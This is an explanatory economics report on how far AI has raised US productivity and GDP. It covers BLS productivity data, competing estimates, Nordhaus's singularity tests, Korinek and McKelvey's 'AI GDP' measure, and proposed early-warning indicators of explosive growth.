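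TFP figures come out once a year. In *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that TFP in private business outside farming grew by 0.8 per cent in 2025, down from 1.5 per cent in 2024. Output grew by 2.6 per cent, capital by 2.7 per cent and labour by 1.1 per cent. Combined inputs grew by 1.7 per cent, which implies a weight of about 0.38 for capital, so capital contributed about 1 percentage point to output growth and labour about 0.7.

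The Bureau of Labor Statistics released the industry figures for 2025 on November 20, 2026. Total factor productivity rose in 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, Targeted News Service reported. A year earlier, in *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), the bureau had counted rises in 13 of 21. These counts weight small and large industries equally, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI made most businesses more productive in 2025.

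Output per worker in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, rose by 13.7 per cent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 per cent for the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) gives averages since 2010 of 7.7 per cent for the sector and 1.2 per cent for the economy, so the sector's output per worker grew six points faster than usual. The sector employs only 1.8 per cent of workers. If it produces about 6 per cent of GDP, the extra six points added less than 0.4 points to national growth. Some of the extra growth may have come from more equipment, because a data centre needs few workers to run very expensive machines.

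### Revisions, hiring and the business cycle

Productivity figures change when statisticians revise their estimates of output or hours. In February 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. In March it lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged (BLS 2026). Its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 rose from 4.9 to 5.2 per cent. These revisions persuaded the economist Alex Imas that AI's gains had begun to appear in national data, as Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* But the revised figures don't show why businesses needed fewer hours than first estimated to produce the same output.

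Other revisions were downward. The first estimate of productivity growth for the last quarter of 2025 was 2.8 per cent, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. By March 24 the bureau had cut it to 1.8 per cent because it had lowered its estimate of output growth from 2.6 per cent to 1.5 per cent, according to FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026).

Productivity also moves with the business cycle. When sales fall, firms keep some workers who have too little to do, so output per hour drops. It rises again when sales recover, even without new technology. Averages over a whole cycle are therefore more informative than single years. After the March revisions, the BLS estimated that productivity had grown by an average of 2.2 per cent a year since the current cycle began at the end of 2019. Growth in the latest year was almost the same, at 2.1 per cent,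 although the first three years of the cycle came before ChatGPT.

The effect of weak hiring on productivity in 2025 and 2026 is harder to judge. Employers who put off hiring may be getting more out of their existing staff, which would temporarily inflate measured productivity. But Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggests that a lack of hiring may be reducing productivity, which could happen if workers stay in jobs that don't suit them.

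### Data centres and imported chips

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, spending $6 billion on imported chips and servers and $4 billion on American construction and equipment. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion, even if no customer ever uses the data centre.

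Building data centres adds hours worked as well as output, so it need not raise output per hour. Once a data centre opens, growth accountants assume its servers earn a normal return, as Oliner and Sichel did with computers, even if customers gain less than the servers cost. To find out whether AI makes its users more productive, economists therefore have to look at what those users produce.

Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent. If such equipment made up 1 per cent of GDP, its growth would have added almost 0.4 percentage points to GDP growth before subtracting imports. But imports of chips and other AI-related goods also surged, and net exports reduced growth.

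Three Federal Reserve researchers, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, try to estimate what remains. They add up the contributions to GDP growth from software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers, and then subtract the effect of net imports of computers and parts. Some imports go to households and have nothing to do with investment, so they first reduce the trade effect by a weight:

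w = CG/(CG + CS)

For imports, CG is the value of all capital goods except vehicles, and CS is the value of consumer goods except food and vehicles. Exports have a matching weight.

Suppose AI-related investment adds 1 percentage point to GDP growth, imports of computers subtract 0.8 points, and *w* is 0.6. The method deducts 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 points, which leaves a net contribution of 0.52. Deducting the full 0.8 points would leave only 0.2. The weight *w* is based on imports of every kind, so if nearly all imported computers now go to data centres, *w* is too low and the method overstates AI's contribution.

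Soto and colleagues find a meaningful net contribution from 2025 to early 2026, but it varied a great deal from quarter to quarter because imports offset much of the investment whenever they rose sharply. Their total also includes ordinary office computers and electrical equipment for factories. Companies' own spending figures also mix AI with other spending. At the end of 2025, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, much of which is for warehouses and deliveries.

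### Three readings

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the productivity take-off had become visible. He estimated that American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost twice the 1.4 per cent average of the previous decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He based this on the new job figures and forecasts that GDP had grown at a 3.7 per cent rate in the last quarter. Brynjolfsson concluded that the United States was entering a "harvest phase", the rising part of the J-curve, in which earlier investment in reorganising work starts to raise productivity.

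The BLS later put official productivity growth for 2025 at 2.1 per cent, above the 1.4 per cent baseline but well below the earlier figure of 2.7 per cent. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, growth was 2.5 per cent. Growth had been 3.0 per cent in 2024, according to CME Group, so it slowed in 2025. Brynjolfsson had warned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

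Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion from much the same data in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than the spread of generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The timing supports their view. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the pickup to the beginning of 2023, only weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around it. Carollo and colleagues nevertheless think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

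Comparisons between industries give mixed results. Soto and colleagues sorted industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, with no clear break when generative AI arrived. Highfill and Samuels found that after 2021 both TFP and labour productivity grew much faster in the industries with the highest AI use than in the rest. When they took 2022 as the year AI became widespread, they estimated that AI raised productivity, but the result weakened when they changed the timing. They had only two years of data after 2021, and in 2023 just 4.4 per cent of companies reported using AI, so their result provides little evidence about generative AI.

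The third reading attributes far more growth to AI. Bontadini and colleagues, whose task-based forecast appeared earlier, calculate that software and software research contributed half of the 2 per cent annual growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. They present this as evidence that AI has already had a significant effect.

### The production effect and the use effect

Bontadini and colleagues divide the economy into an upstream sector that creates knowledge, such as software and research, and a downstream sector that uses it to make everything else. AI can then raise labour productivity in two ways:

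Contribution = ω × (TFP growth in software industries) + s × (growth of software capital per hour)

The first term is the production effect, in which ω is the software industries' share of value added. This share averaged 6.3 per cent in 2017–24. The industries' TFP grew by 5.6 per cent a year. Multiplying these averages gives 0.35 percentage points a year, close to the published 0.37.

The second term is the use effect, in which *s* is the share of business income that goes to the owners of software capital. That share averaged 6.9 per cent, and software capital per hour grew by nearly 10 per cent a year, so the use effect was 0.67 percentage points. The two effects together account for about 1 percentage point of the 2 per cent growth. About a third of the use effect comes from software companies using software to make more software, which is how the calculation includes the idea of AI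 as a better method of innovation.

The two effects are connected, because faster TFP growth in software makes software cheaper and leads firms to buy more of it. For the long run, the framework combines them in one formula:

Extra growth = (ω + s/s_L) × d

Here s_L is labour's share of income, and *d* is how much faster TFP grows in the upstream sector than in the rest of the economy. If ω and *s* are both 6.5 per cent, labour's share is 60 per cent and *d* is 5 points, the extra growth is 0.87 points a year, of which 0.33 comes directly from faster TFP growth upstream and 0.54 from the additional capital. This is why the framework produces larger forecasts than a calculation based only on cost savings, even though the software industries are a small part of the economy.

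### What counts as AI

Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. Bontadini and colleagues count all software as AI-related capital, including payroll systems and computer games. They also count research on software, which they put at 45 per cent of American business research in 2022. Their software industries include newspaper publishers, because the official data don't separate them from software publishers.

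Software also accounted for half of productivity growth before the period that Bontadini and colleagues associate with AI. It contributed 0.4 of the 0.8 percentage points of annual growth in 2012–17, and 1.0 of the 2.0 points in 2017–24. Its contribution more than doubled, but so did growth from everything else. The use of software had been adding more to growth for decades. Oliner and Sichel estimate that it added 0.09 points a year in 1974–90 and 0.27 in 1996–99. Bontadini and colleagues point out that growth was faster after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They acknowledge that more research is needed to show that AI caused the acceleration.

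Counting only generative AI gives a much smaller number for the same years. By the survey estimates in the previous section, the time that generative AI saved at work in late 2024 was worth about 0.8 per cent of output, if workers used all of it productively. Spread over the seven years from 2017 to 2024, that is 0.11 percentage points a year, about a ninth of the contribution from all software. Both figures are consistent with the same productivity statistics. The smaller one leaves out older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that forecast demand or recommend products, so the contribution of AI in a broader sense was probably between the two.

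| | What counts as AI | Period | Capital credited to AI | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | Whatever raised growth above its earlier average | 2025 | Not separated | A take-off has begun |
| Carollo and colleagues | Mainly generative AI | Since late 2022 | Data centres, treated as an investment boom | Small effect on productivity so far |
| Bontadini and colleagues | All software and software research | 2017–24 | Software and research | Half of productivity growth |

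The estimates also depend on which capital is counted as AI. Bontadini and colleagues leave out robots and most computer hardware, although their figures include the cost of computing used to train AI models as part of companies' software research. Including data-centre servers would increase the growth attributed to AI, especially after 2024, when spending on them soared. Brynjolfsson's comparison doesn't require a list of assets, but it attributes to AI everything else that made 2025 better than the average year.

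### Data that would separate the readings

The BLS does not measure AI separately. It captures AI only implicitly, as part of the software that businesses use, according to Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond (*AI and the rise of software investment*, 2026). A first step would be to split AI from other software. In a later paper, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (*Is Software Eating the World?*, 2026) propose tracking the share of income that goes to AI capital and how quickly its rental price changes. If AI were spreading as fast as their first paper suggests, the income share should be rising.

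Cloud computing complicates both measures. A firm that buys a program adds to its software capital, but one that pays a monthly fee for an AI service may be buying a service, in which case the capital belongs to the provider. A switch from buying to renting could make firms appear to use less software. Highfill and Samuels add that statisticians need to know which industries produce AI, how much of it firms get free or bundled with other products, and what it costs after adjusting for quality.

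Comparing productivity growth across industries grouped by their use of generative AI would be the most direct test of what caused the pickup. If generative AI caused it, growth after 2022 should have risen most, relative to each industry's own past, in the industries where workers use generative AI most. If software in general caused it, growth should have risen from about 2017 in the industries that invested most in software. If the business cycle or weak hiring caused it, the pickup should fade in exposed and unexposed industries alike as employers hire again. Excluding the software industries would help, since they can become more productive at making AI before anyone else benefits from using it.

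This test will be slow, because the BLS published its industry TFP figures for 2025 almost eleven months after the year ended. On the same schedule, the figures for 2026 will arrive in November 2027.

### How large AI's contribution would have to be

Even with perfect definitions, quarterly productivity growth would be noisy. It was 5.2 per cent at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2025, 1.8 per cent in the fourth, and 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1 per cent, which implies an average annual rate of about 1.5 per cent in the first two quarters of 2026. Assuming 1.5 per cent for each of those two quarters, the standard deviation of the five quarterly figures, a measure of their typical distance from the average, is 1.6 percentage points.

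Averaging over more quarters reduces the noise. If quarters vary independently, the average of *n* quarters has a standard error of 1.6/√n. A common rule is to take a change seriously once it exceeds two standard errors. If AI adds *g* points to annual growth, the number of quarters needed is therefore

n = (2 × 1.6/g)²

This assumes that the analyst knows exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. In practice, the baseline has to be estimated from past data, which are also noisy. The last column of the table uses a baseline averaged over the previous ten years, the same length of time as Brynjolfsson's baseline.

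| AI's addition to annual growth | Quarters needed if the baseline is known | Quarters needed with a ten-year baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 114 | Never |
| 0.5 points | 41 | Never |
| 1 point | 11 | 14 |
| 2 points | 3 | 3 |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 |

"Never" appears because the uncertainty in the ten-year baseline alone is 0.51 points, and later data cannot reduce it. The Economist estimated AI's recent contribution at 0.25 to 0.5 points. The national figures could neither confirm nor rule out a contribution of that size.

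By the same calculation, growth in a single year would have to exceed the ten-year average by about 1.7 percentage points. Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025 is 1.3 points above that average, and the official figure is 0.7 points above it.

The real wait would probably be longer. Productivity growth has stayed high or low for years at a time, as it did before and after 2004, so neighbouring quarters are not independent and the past average may be the wrong baseline. Revisions of a full point, like the one for late 2025, add uncertainty. A rise that passed the test would show that growth had changed, but not that AI was the cause.

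The important case for transformative AI is a contribution that keeps growing. If it is 0.3 points in 2026 and doubles every year, it reaches 2.4 points in 2029, the first year in which it would stand out, and 19 points in 2032, just below Cotra's threshold of 20. Statisticians would publish the full figures for 2029 early in 2030, about two years before growth became explosive. If the contribution doubled every six months instead, it would pass 1.7 points in 2027 and 20 points about two years later. An analyst who waited for a full year of clear data would then have roughly a year's warning.

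## Two proposed early-warning measures: Nordhaus's tests and "AI GDP"

Productivity statistics alone might provide only a year or two of warning before explosive growth, so economists have proposed measures that could change sooner. Such a measure is useful if it moves well before growth does, seldom moves when no acceleration is coming, and uses regularly published data.

The best-known proposal comes from the economist William Nordhaus. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked whether improvements in computing would eventually accelerate growth across the whole economy. He worked out what signs should appear as such a "singularity" approached, checked American data for them, and concluded that it was not near. The model and results described here are from the version he circulated in January 2017.

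### Why growth could explode

Nordhaus's model has two inputs. One is information capital, such as computers and software, and the other is everything else, mainly labour. Output then grows according to

ΔY/Y = a × (ΔA/A + ΔK/K) + (1 − a) × ΔL/L

This resembles the growth-accounting equation, but A is now the productivity of information capital alone. K is the amount of that capital and *a* is its share of income.

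As information capital improves, the effect on growth depends on how *a* changes, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *a* stays the same. In that case, with *a* at one-third, a constant labour force and capital that becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, growth settles at about 5 per cent. If the elasticity is below 1, *a* shrinks towards zero, and output ends up growing no faster than labour.

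If the elasticity is above 1, firms shift so strongly towards the cheaper input that *a* rises towards 1. Labour then hardly limits production, and output is close to

Y = c × A × K

where *c* is a constant. Each unit of capital produces c × A, which keeps rising. If people invest a fraction *s* of output and capital wears out at rate δ, then

ΔK/K = s × c × A − δ

Output grows at the growth rate of capital plus the growth rate of A, the output per dollar of capital. Capital grows faster as A rises, so output growth has no upper limit. Suppose a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year and people invest a fifth of output. Before depreciation, the capital stock grows by 10 per cent a year. If A rises by 10 per cent a year, a dollar of capital is about ten times as productive after 24 years. It then produces $5 a year, and investment doubles the capital stock annually. Growth accelerates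 even if innovation does not, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes.

Nordhaus simulated this case with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 per cent a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeded 200 per cent a year, the top of his chart. The table shows a similar simulation. It assumes that people invest a fifth of output, capital wears out at 5 per cent a year, and capital is initially worth three years' output and earns a third of income.

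| Year | Growth of output | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 33% |
| 25 | 8% | 50% |
| 40 | 14% | 63% |
| 50 | 20% | 73% |
| 55 | 25% | 78% |

Growth in this economy doubles 25 years before it reaches 20 per cent, so people would have plenty of warning. Tracking capital's share would add little, because it rises with growth rather than before it. Nordhaus took some comfort from the long warning, writing that the displacement of workers was far off and "will flash warning signals" in time for people to plan.

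However, the amount of warning depends heavily on the elasticity. For capital's share to rise from a third to 80 per cent, effective capital per worker (A × K/L) has to grow 33,000-fold if the elasticity is 1.25, but only 64-fold if it is 2.

Growth can also speed up if consumers shift their spending towards industries that improve quickly, though at most to the rate of the fastest-improving industry. Nordhaus found the opposite shift in American data on 89 categories of consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year.

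### The six tests

Nordhaus defined the singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year, the bottom of the range in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. In his simulation, growth passed that level when capital's share of income reached about 80 per cent. He therefore extended the trends in that share, and in information capital's share of all capital, until each reached 80 per cent.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data | Result | Date implied |
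|---|---|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Business, 1948–2014 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth is rising | TFP by decade, 1890–2014 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income is rising | National accounts, 1948–2015 | Positive | 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Private capital since 1960, adjusted for quality | Negative | None |
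| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Value of private capital since 1960 | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Productivity is accelerating outside the IT industries | TFP by industry, 1987–2014 | Negative | None |

The last test checks whether official statistics could be missing a boom. If statisticians underestimate how much the computers that airlines buy have improved, they will also underestimate the airlines' inputs, and the missing improvement will appear as TFP growth in air travel. Nordhaus found no widespread acceleration of TFP growth in industries whose output is easy to measure. The test can't detect unrecorded gains to consumers, but businesses bought 77 per cent of IT goods and services in 2002.

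The elasticity matters most, but the data barely constrain it. Nordhaus's estimates for 1948–2014 range from 0.66 to 1.12. They are below 1 if he allows technology to favour one input steadily over time, and above 1 if he doesn't. An elasticity below 1 would rule out a singularity, while one above 1 would make it inevitable, given enough time. All of these estimates are based on machines that could do only a narrow set of jobs, and AI that can do many more could raise the elasticity.

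The dates the tests imply are even weaker evidence. The date for capital's share extrapolates a rise of 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and Nordhaus suspected that housing and measurement errors explained part of that rise. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that the method uses a small amount of fairly short-term data.

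A more recent model shows that the extrapolation may be unreliable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15 per cent a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. If that happened over four years, labour's share would be falling eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's projection. Growth would also be close to his threshold while capital's share was only about 55 per cent, so anyone waiting for that share to reach 80 per cent would miss the acceleration in growth.

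### The tests on current data

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker updates Nordhaus's tests. It keeps the ones for productivity growth, capital's share and information capital. It drops the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains because nobody publishes regular, reliable estimates of them. It also drops the ratio of capital to output because the ratio could move either way. The ratio could rise at first if firms accumulate machines before those machines raise output much, but it would eventually fall as each machine produced more and more. Nordhaus's equation implies the same fall if one counts machines without adjusting for their quality.

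The lab added interest rates, energy use and, for a given product, the share of spending that goes to owners of capital anywhere in its supply chain. If that share reached 100 per cent for electronics, machines could in effect reproduce themselves without labour.

In July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed "strong" evidence of transformation: capital's share of income, and software and research as a share of business assets. These are close to the two tests that Nordhaus's data passed a decade earlier. Four more showed "mild" evidence: real interest rates, electricity generation, and two measures of how much capital consists of computers or software. The other six, including output and productivity growth, were neutral.

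For each indicator, the lab estimates the range of values that would be likely if the series had stopped trending in 2010. It calls a reading "strong" if it's above 95 per cent of that range and "mild" if it's above 80 per cent. A series that has kept rising at its old pace can therefore count as strong evidence, so a strong reading alone can't show that AI has changed anything. The lab chose this test deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence, and it notes that both strong indicators are continuing their historical upward trends.

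Even if every series had stopped trending in 2010, chance would produce some false alarms. With twelve independent indicators, the probability of at least one strong reading would be 46 per cent, and the expected number of mild or strong readings would be 2.4, compared with the six observed in July. The indicators are not independent, though, since several measure information capital. Readings near a cut-off can also change from month to month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated real interest rates neutral in June and mild in July, with the same explanation both times.

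A rise in information capital has already been a false alarm once. Computing and communications equipment's share of business equipment peaked in the early 2000s, after the dot-com boom, and two decades of mostly slow productivity growth followed. The share has only just returned to that level. The current rise is fast, at least in new spending, with annual investment in computers up by 0.3 per cent of GDP since mid-2023, according to Econbrowser's *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment*.

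Capital's share has a better theoretical basis. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines do all the work of production. In all the main versions, growth rises dramatically and labour's share falls. Because labour's share can fall for many other reasons, the useful signal would be a sudden change in its trend.

### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey instead measure how much AI the United States produces. They work out how many hours the chips in AI data centres ran from the electricity the data centres use, the mix of chips in them and the power each chip draws. They then multiply those hours by each chip's rental price. On this basis, the computing used for AI was worth $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. The amount of computing grew faster than its value, roughly tripling each year. A separate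 calculation from worldwide chip sales gives broadly similar results once they allow for its wider coverage.

They assume that companies use half of this computing for inference, meaning running AI models for users, and half for training and research. To measure how much more inference a dollar buys each year, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. They group models by their scores on standard tests and track the price per token of the cheapest model in each group. A token is a fragment of text about as long as a short word. This price falls by about 97 per cent a year, but answers also become 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of an answer of constant quality falls by 94 per cent. A dollar therefore buys 16 times as much inference as the year before. Since spending also grew about 2.4-fold, real inference output grew 39-fold each year.

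The calculation for training uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. With that estimate, training output grew almost ninefold a year.

Korinek and McKelvey turn these figures into "AI GDP" by imagining that all data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and labour, exports AI services, and invests in new models. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. New chips cancel out because they count equally as imports and as investment.

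In 2025 the island produced training worth $110 billion and services worth $164 billion. Subtracting imports of about $12 billion of electricity and $11 billion of labour leaves an AI GDP of $251 billion, which is 145 per cent more than in 2024 and roughly equal to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew by an estimated 2,600 per cent in 2024 and 2,658 per cent in 2025.

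Korinek and McKelvey calculate the $164 billion from the cost of computing, assuming that services sell for 1.5 times that cost, rather than from companies' reported revenue. For 2024 the same method gives $68 billion, while Collis and Brynjolfsson put the American generative AI revenue of four leading companies at about $7 billion. Much of the difference probably comes from free services, companies' internal use of AI and customers abroad, all of which use electricity in American data centres. Nominal AI GDP therefore measures how much computing companies supply rather than what users choose to pay for it.

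### Where the two and four points come from

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real US GDP would have grown by an extra 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if all the quality improvements had passed directly into final output. They present these figures as upper bounds.

Domar weights allow a rough check. American GDP was about $27.8 trillion in 2023, $29.3 trillion in 2024 and $30.8 trillion in 2025, so AI GDP was 0.15, 0.35 and 0.81 per cent of the total in those years. The simplest calculation multiplies the weight at the start of the year by real growth. For 2025 this gives 0.35 × 26.6, or 9.3 points, which is more than twice the published bound.

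As with Fogel's formula, the large price fall causes this result, because using the starting weight means valuing all the AI of 2025 at 2024 prices. Valuing both years at 2025 prices gives only 0.8 points. The Fisher index, which American statisticians use for GDP, takes the geometric average of the two growth rates.

| Extra growth, percentage points | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| At the earlier year's prices | 3.9 | 9.3 |
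| At the later year's prices | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Fisher index | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| Average weight × logarithm of growth | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Published upper bound | 2 | 4 |

The Fisher results are close to the published bounds. They include growth in spending on AI, which statistics could record without adjusting for quality. Excluding that growth, the Fisher results are 1.9 and 4.5 points.

A yearly Fisher index still works poorly when prices fall by 94 per cent in a year. Comparing each month with the previous one would bring the result close to the fourth row, which assumes that prices and spending changed steadily through the year. The bounds would then be about 1 and 2 points, half the published ones.

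The cumulative figure for AI GDP in 2025, in 2023 prices, was $31.2 trillion, slightly more than US GDP. Treating this as AI's contribution would be as misleading as valuing a million translations at $50 each.

### Benchmark gains and useful work

Korinek and McKelvey's deflator assumes that models with the same benchmark score are equally valuable to their users, and that the same amount of output from a better model is worth correspondingly more. They acknowledge that the link between scores and economic value is uncertain. People use powerful models for simple tasks, where a higher score makes no difference, and use AI for tasks that barely matter.

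Surveys of users can test whether AI's benefits grow as fast as its output. Between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, Bick and colleagues' estimate of the working time that AI saves rose by about half. Inference output growing 39-fold a year would have risen about 240-fold over the same eighteen months. The survey caps its answers and may miss work done by unattended AI agents, but the amount left out would have to be enormous to explain the whole gap. Measured by time saved, the benefit at work grew more slowly than even nominal spending on AI computing.

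Productivity data support the same conclusion. Nordhaus's sixth test implies that unrecorded improvements in the AI that firms buy should appear as TFP growth in those firms' industries. Business-sector TFP grew by only 0.8 per cent in 2025, so an extra 4 points of growth can't have reached measured business output. Some gains could be missing because statisticians measure the quality of services badly. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that such errors are already large enough to matter much for headline GDP.

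The result is very sensitive to the deflator. They note that price falls of 20 to 30 per cent a year already count as outliers in official statistics on technology. If the deflator fell by 30 per cent a year instead of 94 per cent, inference output would have grown about 3.5-fold in 2025 instead of 39-fold.

Quality-adjusted AI output would therefore signal a growth takeoff all the time, whether or not one was coming. For most of the last century, an observer could have wrongly predicted a takeoff from progress in computers. Nordhaus found that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth did not take off during that period.

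### When AI competes with wages

Korinek and McKelvey think AI may eventually affect GDP differently from computers, because it could replace workers instead of only making them more productive. At present, AI companies compete mainly with each other and with last year's models, so prices collapse. For now, the island is therefore like the computer-exporting country described earlier, whose foreign customers get most of the gain. Korinek and McKelvey argue that once AI can do most of what workers do, buyers will compare its price with a wage. AI prices might then stop falling or even rise, and growth in AI production would add to GDP much more directly.

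The argument also requires computing to remain scarce. Suppose a bookkeeper costs $30 an hour and an AI system can do the same work with 50 cents' worth of computing. If AI companies compete and can easily add capacity, they will charge close to 50 cents for that work, whatever bookkeepers earn. But if AI can do most other office jobs as well, firms may want far more computing than exists. They will then bid up its price until using AI costs nearly as much as the workers it replaces.

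The effect on measured GDP could be abrupt. Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that in 2025 the United States had the equivalent of 10.7 million Nvidia H100 chips running at any time, and that each cost about $2.34 an hour to rent. If each chip could do one person's job and its rent rose to $30 an hour, the computing would be worth $2.8 trillion a year, or 9 per cent of GDP, up from less than 1 per cent. Further growth in computing would then have a large weight in GDP growth, until computing became so abundant that wages and rents both fell.

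In that case, rents for AI chips would rise even as companies installed more of them. At the same time, the quality-adjusted price of inference would level off, spending on AI would grow at least as fast as capacity, and labour's share of income would drop. Wages need not fall at first. In Nordhaus's simulation, they eventually rise by 200 per cent a year while labour's share goes to zero.

Chip rents are the most direct of these signals, but a shortage of parts can also raise them. Korinek and McKelvey mention that computing prices have been rising. Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve suggest watching South Korean export prices for memory chips, because memory has become a bottleneck and two Korean companies make about 70 per cent of the world's supply of the main type. If rents and memory prices rise together, a shortage is a more likely explanation than competition with wages.

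Demand for AI may also stop keeping up with falling prices. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, points out that the elasticity of demand for computation has been close to 1 for decades, which is why IT's share of the economy has stayed broadly constant. If that continues, AI could transform some fields, such as programming and mathematics, while its share of the economy stays small. Quiggin finds this outcome slightly more plausible at the moment but thinks no one can be sure.

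### What official data can add

In a July 2026 note, Soto and colleagues arrange public data in the order they expect AI's effects to appear: AI first becomes more capable and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and finally productivity and jobs change.

For capability, they use METR's estimates of the longest software tasks AI can complete half the time, with length measured by how long an expert would need. These estimates would give the earliest warning, but they have the same weakness as benchmark scores, and the cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems can delay its use for years. The note includes no series for AI prices because posted prices, which Korinek and McKelvey's deflator relies on, may differ from what businesses pay under private contracts.

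For investment, the researchers combine technology companies' capital spending with official figures on data-centre construction, computer purchases and chip production. A boom in these figures shows what companies expect from AI, not what it has achieved. A slowdown would also be ambiguous, because companies might have enough capacity, expect lower returns or no longer be able to borrow cheaply. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but the headline results don't show how much.

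Employment data could change before productivity does. Early evidence suggests that AI reduces the hiring of young workers more than it causes layoffs, so Soto and colleagues compare unemployment at ages 20 to 24 with unemployment at 25 to 54. They also track job openings and layoffs in the information sector. All of these figures are available monthly. But young people also suffer first when hiring slows for ordinary reasons, as it did in 2025. Soto and colleagues would infer a broader shift if exposed workers' prospects changed for a sustained period, if productivity rose along with investment, or if productivity growth in exposed industries increasingly outpaced growth in others. In July they judged that the economy was still building up AI and that no broad displacement of workers had begun.

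Coyle and Poquiz argue that the existing categories would miss much of the change. If statisticians had recorded trade between industries during the Industrial Revolution, their tables would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory. To measure that, they would have had to count factories and urban textile workers. AI could likewise change how firms work without changing what they buy and sell.

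One proposal is for labour-force surveys to ask people which tasks they do, how long each takes and what technology they use. Firms could report how long it takes to produce something, and statisticians could collect records of the AI services that firms buy. Time data would have directly recorded the gains from steamships and just-in-time manufacturing. Such data would also help where AI reduces recorded output. For example, if a chatbot answers a medical question that once required a paid appointment, the patient is better off but GDP falls.

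Statistical agencies don't yet publish most of these data regularly. The 2025 revision of the international rules for national accounts makes AI a separate type of software, which should eventually help. In the meantime, Coyle and Poquiz recommend electricity production as an indicator, since countries already measure it well. This indicator understates the growth of AI because chips keep becoming more efficient. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's electricity bill doubled in 2025 while its computing tripled.

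### Comparing the indicators

| Indicator | Likely lead over growth | False alarms | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task lengths | Years | Likely, since AI may be able to do work that firms don't yet give it | Regular, mostly software tasks |
| Quality-adjusted AI GDP | Years | Constant so far | Occasional research estimate |
| Nominal AI GDP as a share of GDP | Perhaps a few years | Likely in an investment boom | Occasional research estimate |
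| Information capital's share | Perhaps years | One around 2000 | Yearly |
| Real interest rates | Years, if investors foresee the change | Frequent, since many things move them | Daily |
| Chip rents rising along with capacity | Short | Shortages of parts | Incomplete, many contracts are private |
| Young workers' unemployment and hiring | Short | Every economic slowdown | Monthly |
| Labour's share of income | Little or none | Slow decline since about 2000 | Quarterly |
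| Task and time-use surveys | Perhaps years | Unknown | Not yet regular |

The measures that give the earliest warning are the least specific, because they track what AI could do rather than what firms have done with it. Interest rates partly escape this trade-off. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so rates could rise before AI affects output at all. But rates would give no warning if investors failed to see the change coming, and a rise caused by government borrowing would look much the same.

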